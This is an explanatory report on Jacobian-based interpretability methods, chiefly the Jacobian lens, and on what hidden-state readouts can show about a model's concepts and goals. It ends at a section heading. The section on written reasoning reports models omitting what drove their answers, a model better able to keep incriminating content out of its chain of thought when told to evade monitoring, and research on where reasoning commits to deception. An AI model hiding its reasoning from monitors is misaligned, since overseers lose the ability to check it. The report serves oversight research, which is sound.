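# Finding concepts inside language models with Jacobian methods, and what they show about a model's goals

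## Hidden states, concept directions and four claims to keep apart

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and much of the information in them never appears in its output. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. One family of methods uses derivatives, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to a small change in another, to search the hidden states for directions that represent concepts the model has not yet put into words. The best known of these methods, the Jacobian lens, was introduced in July 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It turns a hidden state into a short list of words. If the list includes "fake" or "secretly", how well it supports a conclusion about the model's intentions depends on what a hidden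 state is and on what exactly someone measured in it.

### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8". It must somehow identify the animal as a spider to do this, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. An intermediate concept is one, like spider here, that the model needs to reach its answer but doesn't write.

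At every token position the transformer keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries. Researchers call it the residual stream. At the start, the vector at the last position of the prompt encodes little more than the fact that the token there is "is". It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is the only way anything about webs or legs can reach the position of "is". The other part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that the vector after layer ℓ is a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out as a sum:

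h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. In this report, a hidden state is the value of the vector at one layer and one position.

The model converts the vector into token probabilities only after the last layer. It first rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies that token's row with the vector entry by entry and adds up the products. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 3, 1 and 0, the powers would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1,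 and the probabilities about 84%, 11% and 4%.

The unembedding matrix converts the last layer's output vector into a score for each token. The model has no equivalent matrix for vectors from the middle layers, where one would expect to find a representation of "spider".

### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually assume that a model represents a concept such as "spider" as a direction, a particular pattern across all of the several thousand numbers in a hidden state. One entry usually doesn't stand for one concept, because single entries and single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. To measure how strongly a concept is present, one multiplies the hidden state by the concept's direction entry by entry and adds up the products, the same operation that gives a logit. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. They define a concept as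 any reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it, so some concept directions may have no good name in English.

A fair amount of evidence supports the hypothesis. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties from hidden states, and adding a single direction to a state often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. In some well-documented exceptions, however, a model spreads a feature over several interacting dimensions or computes with it nonlinearly. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a law.

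A model seems to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. A second assumption, the superposition hypothesis, is that the directions share the space and overlap a little. For example, three concepts can be represented in a plane by three arrows of length 1 that start at one point, 120 degrees apart. A state that contains only the first concept, at strength 2, gives a reading of 2 for that concept and −1 for each of the others. If negative readings count as "absent", the result is correct. If the second concept is also added at strength 2, the two concepts that are present each read 1, half their true strength, and the third reads −2. Overlap makes readings less accurate, and the errors grow when more concepts are active together. The problem is much milder in thousands of dimensions, where an enormous number of directions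 can be nearly perpendicular, but it does not disappear. It affects any method that gives every vocabulary token its own direction, as the Jacobian lens does, because vocabularies have more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

Superposition is also unproven for large models. It predicts neurons that respond to unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons arose even though the network had room to represent every feature separately.

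### What a Jacobian measures

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as its input changes. If a small change in the input changes the output by five times as much, the derivative is 5. A function with several inputs and outputs has one derivative for each pair of input and output, and the Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives.

Consider a function that turns two numbers, a and b, into two others, the product ab and the sum a + 3b. At a = 2 and b = 5 the outputs are 10 and 17. Raising a by 0.01 gives 10.05 and 17.01. Raising b by 0.01 instead gives 10.02 and 17.03. The Jacobian at this point is therefore:

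| | per unit of a | per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| change in ab | 5 | 2 |
| change in a + 3b | 1 | 3 |

The table can be used to predict the effect of any small change to the inputs without running the function again. If a increases by 0.01 and b decreases by 0.01, the predicted changes are +0.03 and −0.02, and the true changes are +0.0299 and −0.02.

The prediction gets worse for larger changes to the inputs. If both inputs rise by 1, the table predicts that the product will rise by 7, but it rises by 8. The table also applies to only one starting point. At a = 4 and b = 1, its top row would be 1 and 4 instead of 5 and 2. The bottom row would stay the same, because a weighted sum responds to changes in its inputs the same way at every starting point.

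In a language model, the inputs are the thousands of coordinates of a hidden state at some layer, and the outputs are the coordinates of the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. Multiplying the Jacobian by a concept direction predicts how the final state would shift if the hidden state moved slightly in that direction. The unembedding matrix turns that shift into changes in the logits, and the size of such a change is the output's sensitivity to the direction. As in the small example, the prediction holds only for small movements, and the Jacobian differs from one text to another because a transformer is far from a plain weighted sum.

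Sensitivity is also different from presence. A Jacobian gives the effect of adding a little "spider" to the state, and that effect can be large even when the state contains no "spider". Measuring how much "spider" is already there requires looking at the state itself.

### Observing a state and intervening on it

Observing a hidden state means recording it during a normal run and computing something from the record, without changing the run. This can show that "spider" is present whenever the model answers "8", but not that the answer depended on it. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), illustrates this worry with a scoreboard, which follows a game perfectly but has no effect on it.

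To test whether a concept direction affects the model's output or only correlates with it, researchers change the hidden state partway through a run and let the remaining layers continue from the altered state. Steering adds a multiple of the concept direction to the state. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along that direction. For example, if the state is (3, 4) and the concept direction is (1, 0), steering with strength 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). A coordinate swap exchanges the strengths of two concept directions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. On the spider prompt, swapping "spider" and "ant" changes the answer from "8" to "6".

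A derivative predicts what a very small alteration to the run would do, without anyone making that alteration. It is therefore stronger evidence about cause and effect than a correlation, but weaker than an intervention of realistic size.

If adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, that direction affects refusal. But Barez and colleagues point out that it may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. So if ablating a direction changes nothing, the ablation may have missed another representation of the same concept.

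### Why the model's written reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People also want to read the hidden states because this text can leave out what drove the answer, and because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, as on the spider prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and others in which a model kept writing long after its answer was fixed.

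Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, still recommended monitoring this text, but warned that its usefulness might be fragile. Later evidence mostly supports the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it reflects Astra's abilities more than its ordinary behavior. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason with no written steps. That ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and the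 researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models scale. It is unclear how large the gap between written reasoning and computation already is, because no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests of whether the two match, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

### Four claims about a concept in a hidden state

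Suppose a method finds "spider" in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. People might draw any of four conclusions from this, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

1. The state encodes the concept. Someone who saw only the numbers could tell that spiders are involved.
2. The model uses the concept. Its answer depends on "spider" being there.
3. The signal tracks good reasoning. It looks different when the model reasons well and when it reasons badly.
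4. The model has a goal. Some outcome guides what it does.

Hidden states commonly encode information that the model doesn't use. For example, they can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Gurnee and colleagues found a case of this with passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so that task didn't depend on the concept even though the lens had detected it.

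Showing that a model uses a concept doesn't show that it reasons well. A model that mistook the web-spinning animal for an ant and answered "6" legs would be using its intermediate concept just as a model that answers "8" does. To show that a signal tracks good reasoning, researchers have to compare many sound and unsound attempts at the same kind of problem and check that the signal distinguishes them, preferably better than problem difficulty alone would.

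The claim about goals is different, because a model can use a concept without having a goal related to it. In the spider prompt, the model needs and uses the concept of a spider, but nothing in its behaviour aims at spiders. A goal here means a lasting state that leads a model to choose whatever actions bring about some outcome, even when circumstances change. This is only a working definition, because the field still lacks precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" that could be used to measure an AI system, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians.

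The definition draws on two older ideas. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the outcomes that give an agent its reasons for choosing one course of action over another. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a stream has no aim by that test, because it would stay where it was if the water ran somewhere else.

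In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, instructing it to walk to a goal square on a grid. They mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and the model did about equally well each time. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. They also trained classifiers on the hidden states and recovered a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal square. The map alone would only have supported the claim that the states encode where the square is. The tests on rearranged grids showed that the model's moves followed the square, which the prompt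 had given it as a goal.

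## Measuring how much an output depends on a concept in one text

Researchers were using derivatives to measure a concept's influence on a network for years before the Jacobian lens. The earlier methods take the derivative at one input, or average it over a few similar inputs. They take little compute and are often informative, but they can be badly wrong when the effect of a small change to a hidden state doesn't predict the effect of a large one.

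### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to know whether an image classifier relies on concepts that people would recognise, such as stripes when it labels a picture "zebra". Their method has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures. Run both through the network and record the hidden states at one layer.
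2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of hidden states. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector perpendicular to that surface, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute how the "zebra" logit responds to a small step along that vector. This number is the directional derivative.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the directional derivative is positive.

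The third step computes the directional derivative as a dot product, ∇h · v, where ∇h is the list of derivatives of the logit with respect to each entry of the hidden state and v is the concept vector with length 1. With ∇h = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so adding a little of the "striped" concept would slightly raise the zebra logit. The score is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive derivative, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. It ignores the size of the derivatives, so a concept that raises the logit only slightly in every picture still scores 1.0.

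A bigger problem is that any set of pictures produces a vector, even a set with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This removed a false result at one layer, where "dotted" had seemed important for zebras. The test doesn't guarantee that a vector represents the concept it is named after. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, so that vector probably reflected business clothes.

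They also ran a test where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They wrote captions into pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, made some of the captions wrong, and trained four networks with different amounts of wrong captions. If a network still classified well when the captions were removed, it must have been using the picture. By this measure, the networks relied on the picture for cabs, but whether they did so for cucumbers depended on how many of the training captions were wrong. The concept scores followed the same pattern.

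### Sanity checks on saliency maps

A saliency map takes the same kind of derivative with respect to each pixel and highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from the caption experiment and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

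In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer, Goodfellow and Kim tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, networks with randomised parameters produced maps similar to those of the trained network. Randomising the parameters removes what the network learned in training, so if the map stays much the same, it mostly reflects something else, perhaps the shapes in the picture, even if it looks sensible to a person. Kindermans and colleagues found a different weakness in 2017: processing steps with no meaning for the task, such as shifting all the input values by a constant, could change the maps considerably.

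Both findings can hold even when the derivatives are computed correctly, because a correct derivative may not answer the question people have about the network. The same checks make sense for language models, because a readout that looks just as meaningful with random weights, or along random directions, is poor evidence about what the model has learned.

### Attribution patching

Concept vectors require someone to choose a concept first. But researchers often need to find which parts of a model matter for an answer, and the standard test for this is activation patching. They run the model on the spider prompt and on a matching prompt about ants, copy one component's activation from the ant run into the spider run, and measure how far the logit of "8" falls. A component can be a neuron, a hidden state or an attention head. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel to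 bring in information from other positions.

This test is too slow to run on everything. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and each one needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (activation in the ant run − activation in the spider run) · gradient

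The gradient is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation, computed in the spider run. If the activation is (3, 1) in the spider run and (1, 2) in the ant run, the difference is (−2, 1). With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2), the estimated effect is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. Estimating the effect for every component in the model takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once.

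The method is useful in safety research. *The Point of No Return* (2026) studies where a model's reasoning commits to deception. It pairs a deceptive continuation with an honest one and uses attribution patching to rank attention heads by the estimated effect of replacing their activations from the deceptive continuation with those from the honest one.

### When the derivative is zero but the effect is not

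Attribution patching can miss an effect when the output has stopped responding to small changes in the input, a problem researchers call saturation. For example, the function y = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, y is 1 and the derivative is 0. Setting x to 0 lowers y by 1, but attribution patching multiplies the change in x, −2, by the derivative, 0, and so predicts no effect.

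Derivatives are particularly likely to underestimate the effect of large changes in attention scores. A softmax turns these scores into weights between 0 and 1, which set how much one position takes from another. Suppose a weight is 0.001. Its derivative with respect to its score is also about 0.001, which predicts that raising the score by 6.9 will bring the weight to about 0.008. The weight actually rises to about 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes large once its score rises by about log(1/α). How often this matters depends on the intervention. In the same study, 90% of the effect of swapping a whole hidden state remained when the attention weights were frozen, while pushes along directions found by training had side effects that came largely from changes in those weights.

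Kramár and colleagues also found that gradient-based estimates can miss an important component when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total almost zero. They deal with saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using derivatives only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

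They recommend using attribution patching as a first filter, then running real patching on the top-ranked components. The second step catches components whose importance the estimate exaggerates, but misses any that the estimate wrongly ranks low. To check for these, they suggest patching random groups of the remaining components.

### How large the errors are

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect but only the 27th-largest estimate, because the estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4.

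Most of the error came from how the network responded after the patched component, rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. The component's curvature (how fast its derivative changes) was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole path to the output. Zhang and Wang therefore add a correction based on the second derivative along the patch. In the earlier example of the product ab, the first derivatives fell short by 1, and this correction adds exactly that amount.

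The correction works less reliably in real models. When Llama-3.1-8B had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, applying the correction in five smaller steps cut the error from about 20% to 3.5%. When the same model had to recall facts, the error only fell from 53% to 49%, and most of the error also remained in the other models tested on factual recall. This is a problem for studying concepts with a gradient from a single text, because recalling a fact about a spider is the kind of process such a study would examine. The correction also can't help with min(x, 1) at x = 2, where the first and second derivatives are both zero.

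Attribution patching can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and true effects in models that control robots. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers changed the directions in the robot's instructions, the estimated effect was the largest positive one of any change they tried, but the true effect was negative.

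### Writing one forward pass as a linear map

A different approach changes how one takes the derivative. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, showed that one can write a language model's whole computation on one input as a sum of matrices, each multiplied by one input token's vector:

y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + J_k⁺x_k

Here x₁ to x_k are the vectors for the k input tokens, and y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian. To compute it, he runs the model normally, then treats three things as constants when taking derivatives: the attention weights, the factor by which each normalisation step rescales a vector, and the nonlinear part of each activation function. The remaining computation is linear in the input. The sum reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one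 in a million, whereas multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not.

Swish, a common activation function, shows what the freezing does. It multiplies x by the sigmoid of x, which is between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid gives a slope of 0.88, and 0.88 × 2 is exactly the output. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and 1.09 × 2 is 2.18, which is too high. If x rises to 3, the true output is 2.86. Extrapolating from x = 2 with the ordinary derivative gives an estimate of 2.85, while the frozen slope gives only 2.64.

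The detached Jacobian works well for splitting up an output the model has already produced, and the ordinary Jacobian for predicting the effect of a small change. Golden says his matrices are valid only for the input he computed them on, so every new text needs new ones. They are still useful for examining a single prediction. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". A few directions account for nearly all of each matrix, and when Golden translated them into tokens, "most" and "one" came up often on the output side and "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side.

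Relevance patching, a 2025 variant of attribution patching that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes, also uses freezing. Like standard attribution patching, it multiplies the difference between two activations by a gradient, but it holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant when computing that gradient. This is meant to match real patching more closely, but the gradient then leaves out any effect that works by changing the attention weights.

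Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use derivatives from one prompt to estimate how strongly the model's internal features contribute to one another and to the output. The features are concept-like directions that a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned from the model's activations. Zhang and Wang group this work and a 2026 study of emotion concepts with other methods that apply attribution to features instead of the raw neurons and attention heads used in earlier work. They note that the feature extractor's own nonlinearity may add to the error, and they leave measuring that error to future work.

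### One map for each relation

All these derivatives belong to a single input. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one Jacobian could serve for many. They studied relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. In "Miles Davis plays the", the model must get from its hidden state at "Davis" to a final state from which it can predict "trumpet". If s is the hidden state of the subject, here Miles Davis, the approximation is:

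final state ≈ βWs + b

They computed W by averaging the Jacobian from the subject's state to the final state over eight examples of the same relation. They averaged the constant vector b over the same examples. The number β makes the map steeper. They needed it because the averaged Jacobian underestimated how far the final state moves from one subject to another, by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.3 in the four relations for which they report it. With β = 2.25, the map's average agreement with GPT-J, their main test model, rose from 43% to 59%.

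Hernandez and colleagues tested the map on 47 relations, counting how often it gave the same first token as the full model on new subjects. For 48% of the relations, it matched the model on a majority of subjects. It worked well for country capitals and the sports that athletes play. For company chief executives, neither this map nor the other linear methods they tried got above 6%, even though GPT-J itself could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The worst failures were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

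Where the maps worked, they could also be used in reverse. By inverting W, the researchers could calculate how to change the state at "Miles Davis" so that GPT-J would continue with "guitar". On average, such edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time. This is evidence from intervening on the model, and the edits often succeeded even for relations where the map's own predictions were mediocre.

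The maps could also recover correct answers that the model's hidden state encoded but the model didn't give. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeats the error. On prompts like this, its top prediction was correct 2% of the time, but applying the map to its hidden state at the subject, such as "England", ranked the correct answer first 54% of the time.

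In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between relations in OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% agreement for capital cities but 7.5% for the names of people's fathers. They think this depends mainly on what the model has already encoded about the subject. To test this, they computed Jacobians on the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with other subjects of the same type in the blank, and checked how highly the resulting readout ranked the model's answer to each relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. Their explanation is plausible, since a country brings its capital to mind more readily than a person brings their father to mind. But some of the agreement may not depend on the subject at all. When asked where people studied, the model gave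 "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people, which a map can match without any information about the person.

### Why one text is not enough

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general disposition to say a word when a concept is present with how that text uses the concept. No correction for curvature would separate the two. On the spider prompt, moving the hidden state towards "spider" should make the word "spider" more likely, as it would in most texts. It should also make "8" more likely, but only because this prompt asks about legs.

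Suppose the move raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of a thousand texts. It also raises the logit of "8" by 3 in the one text about legs, but doesn't change it in the others. Someone who reads only that text's Jacobian will conclude that the direction stands for "8". The average effect over all the texts is 0.003 on "8" and 1 on "spider".

Hernandez and colleagues also averaged, but all eight of their examples used the subject in the same way, so the average preserves that use. For example, a map built from prompts about capitals turns "England" into "London". To find which concepts a state contains without choosing the question beforehand, one has to average over texts that require different information.

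## The Jacobian lens: averaging sensitivity over many texts

The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over a thousand unrelated texts. For each layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines one matrix:

J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. Positions before t are left out because a change at one position of a transformer can't affect earlier ones. Including later positions means the matrix also captures how a state affects what the model writes several words later. If the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, J_ℓ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of average derivatives.

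To get a readout from a hidden state h, one computes:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying h by J_ℓ replaces all the remaining layers with their average effect and translates the state into the coordinates of the final layer. The formula then applies the same steps the model applies to its own final state, which are the last rescaling ("norm"), the unembedding matrix and the softmax. The rescaling divides the vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed, learned factor. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the readout, a ranked list of words. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to an older method called the logit lens.

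The size of the translated vector doesn't affect the ranking. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the rescaling divides all the scores by the same positive number, and neither this step nor softmax changes their order. So the lens doesn't need the factor β that Hernandez and colleagues used to make their relation maps steeper. It also has no counterpart to their constant vector b, and it mixes effects on many positions, so a word's probability in the readout is not the probability that the model will write it next.

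*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that the size of J_ℓ is arbitrary. Doubling every number in the hidden states at one layer and adjusting the later weights to compensate would leave the model's outputs exactly the same, but it would halve the Jacobian from that layer. We therefore can't draw conclusions about the model by comparing the size of J_ℓ between layers. This rescaling doesn't change the ranks in the readout.

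*J-Space* (2026), an introduction to the method, shows a readout from Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, for the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appears in the readout at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the top words are body parts, such as "legs" and "claws".

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates and the vocabulary has only two words. At the final layer, the first coordinate is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". The hidden state at some middle layer is h = (1, 3).

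There are two equally common contexts. In both, the later layers pass coordinate 1 on unchanged. In context A they double coordinate 2, and in context B they double it and reverse its sign. The Jacobians are:

| | context A | context B | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect of coordinate 1 on "spider" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| effect of coordinate 2 on "ant" | 2 | −2 | 0 |

All the other entries are zero. Multiplying h by the average Jacobian gives (1, 0), so "spider" is the top word in the readout, with about 80% after the rescaling and the softmax. Without the Jacobian, the scores would come directly from the coordinates of h, and "ant" would get about 71%.

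Coordinate 2 is three times as large as coordinate 1 and has the stronger effect on the output in each context. But it makes "ant" more likely in one context and less likely in the other, so it isn't a general disposition to say "ant". Coordinate 1 favours "spider" in both contexts, so "spider" is the right answer if the aim is to find what the state disposes the model to say across contexts. That answer doesn't predict the output in context A, where the final scores are 1 for "spider" and 6 for "ant".

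The result also depends on how common each context is. If three-quarters of the contexts were like A, the average effect of coordinate 2 would be 1 instead of 0. The translated state would be (1, 3), and "ant" would come first. A lens therefore depends on the texts chosen to fit it as well as on the model. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) studies when such an average comes close to the best possible linear readout.

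### Computing the matrices

It would be very slow to compute the derivative for every pair of positions separately. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs in which t′ is at or after t. The algorithm in Gurnee and colleagues handles them all together:

1. Run the model on a text and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final state and add up its values at all positions. One backward pass from this sum gives its derivatives with respect to every stored hidden state, at all layers at once.
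3. Average these derivatives over the positions of the text. The result is one row of the text's matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other coordinate of the final state, which completes the matrices for this text.
5. Do the same for the other texts and average the matrices, giving each text equal weight.

The sum in step 2 includes final states at positions before t, which the definition excludes. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes that these states don't change the sum because their derivatives are zero. That study fits the lens to Mamba models, which carry information forward through a recurrent state.

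According to the documentation of *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, the algorithm sums the effects on the target positions, although the definition calls for their mean. In a text of three tokens, the first position affects three final states, the second two and the third one, which makes six pairs. Dividing the summed effects by the three source positions gives twice the mean over the six pairs. For texts of equal length, the difference is always a constant factor, which the rescaling in the readout removes.

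Coding errors are harder to notice than one might expect. The author of *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* made four wrong attempts, all of which gave plausible numbers, and found the errors only by comparing the results with a published lens. One of them was to record the state that enters a layer instead of the state that leaves it. This computes the neighbouring layer's matrix, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one, close enough to pass for noise. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.)

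*JLence*, an independent reimplementation for the open models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, checks the derivatives more directly. It moves a hidden state slightly in both directions, measures how far the final states shift, and compares this with the shift the Jacobian predicts. The two differed by 0.5% to 2.1%, which confirms that the derivatives are correct. The check does not test whether the words in the readout describe the state well.

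### How much text and computing the lens needs

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in their experiments, from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The sequences resemble the text used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. When they varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000, about 10 were enough to give better results than the logit lens and the tuned lens, another older method, and adding more brought modest gains. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 sequences are enough for a usable lens.

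Fitting the lens takes the most computation. Each text requires one backward pass for every coordinate of the hidden state, so a model with 4,096 coordinates needs about 4.1 million passes for 1,000 texts. *JLence* used much smaller collections of text and, on an Apple computer with 64 GB of memory, computed full sets of matrices in about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20 minutes for one with 9 billion. The work is easy to split across several machines, which can process different texts and average their matrices at the end.

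One can also use fewer backward passes than there are coordinates by accepting some noise. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) starts each pass from a random vector c instead of a single coordinate. The pass returns g = J_ℓᵀc, where J_ℓᵀ is J_ℓ with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying every entry of g by every entry of c gives a table of numbers that estimates J_ℓᵀ. A single table is a very poor estimate, but the entries of c are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so the errors cancel over many random vectors and the average of the tables approaches J_ℓᵀ.

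A lens fits only one set of weights, so further training can make it out of date. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, but the available lens had been fitted to the version before that training. The researchers fitted a new lens on 100 sequences of Wikipedia text and kept the old one as a secondary measure.

This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to follow a model through training. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) compares the lens with its own method, which needs little preparation but reruns the remaining layers for every reading. Fitting the Jacobian lens took 18 times as long in one comparison, and 44 times in another, as preparing the other method and reading all the test texts with it. By the paper's formula, a Jacobian lens fitted on 1,000 texts, for a model with 4,096 coordinates and 32 layers, takes less total computation than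 the first-order version of that method only after about 124,000 texts have been read at every layer.

Once the matrices have been computed, using them takes little computation. With 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a full readout takes about 17 million multiplications for J_ℓ and 524 million for W_U, so most of the computation goes to scoring the vocabulary. Someone who wants to watch for only 1,000 words can compute the directions for those words in advance, and each reading then takes about 4 million multiplications.

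### Variants of the calculation

The lens that Gurnee and colleagues used for Sonnet 4.5 differs slightly from the general formula at the start of this section, because it measures effects on the state after the second-to-last layer instead of the last. Including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in refining the next-token prediction.

They also tried other changes:

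- *Frozen attention patterns.* Like relevance patching, this variant holds the attention weights fixed, so it counts only changes in the information that attention carries.
- *Present only or future only.* One variant counts only the effect on the final state at the same position, and the other counts only the effects on later positions.
- *Median instead of mean.* A few texts produce very large derivatives, which can dominate a mean. The median of each matrix entry is less sensitive to them.

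Five versions of the calculation, each tried with the mean and with the median, performed similarly on two tests. One test measured how high the lens ranked an intermediate concept that the model was known to need. The other measured how much the model's output changed when the concept's direction was removed from the hidden state. Taking the mean with the second-to-last layer as the target was slightly better at finding concepts, and freezing the attention patterns sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output. Leaving out the first few tokens of each text, or positions just before punctuation, brought no meaningful improvement.

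The choice of recipe seems to matter little for the concepts tested, which all had one-token names. All the comparisons used Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear whether the choice matters more in smaller models. It is somewhat surprising that freezing attention makes so little difference, since derivatives for attention weights are often badly wrong in a single text. This may be because changes in attention depend heavily on the text and so largely cancel in the average, but the experiments don't test this.

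### One direction for each token

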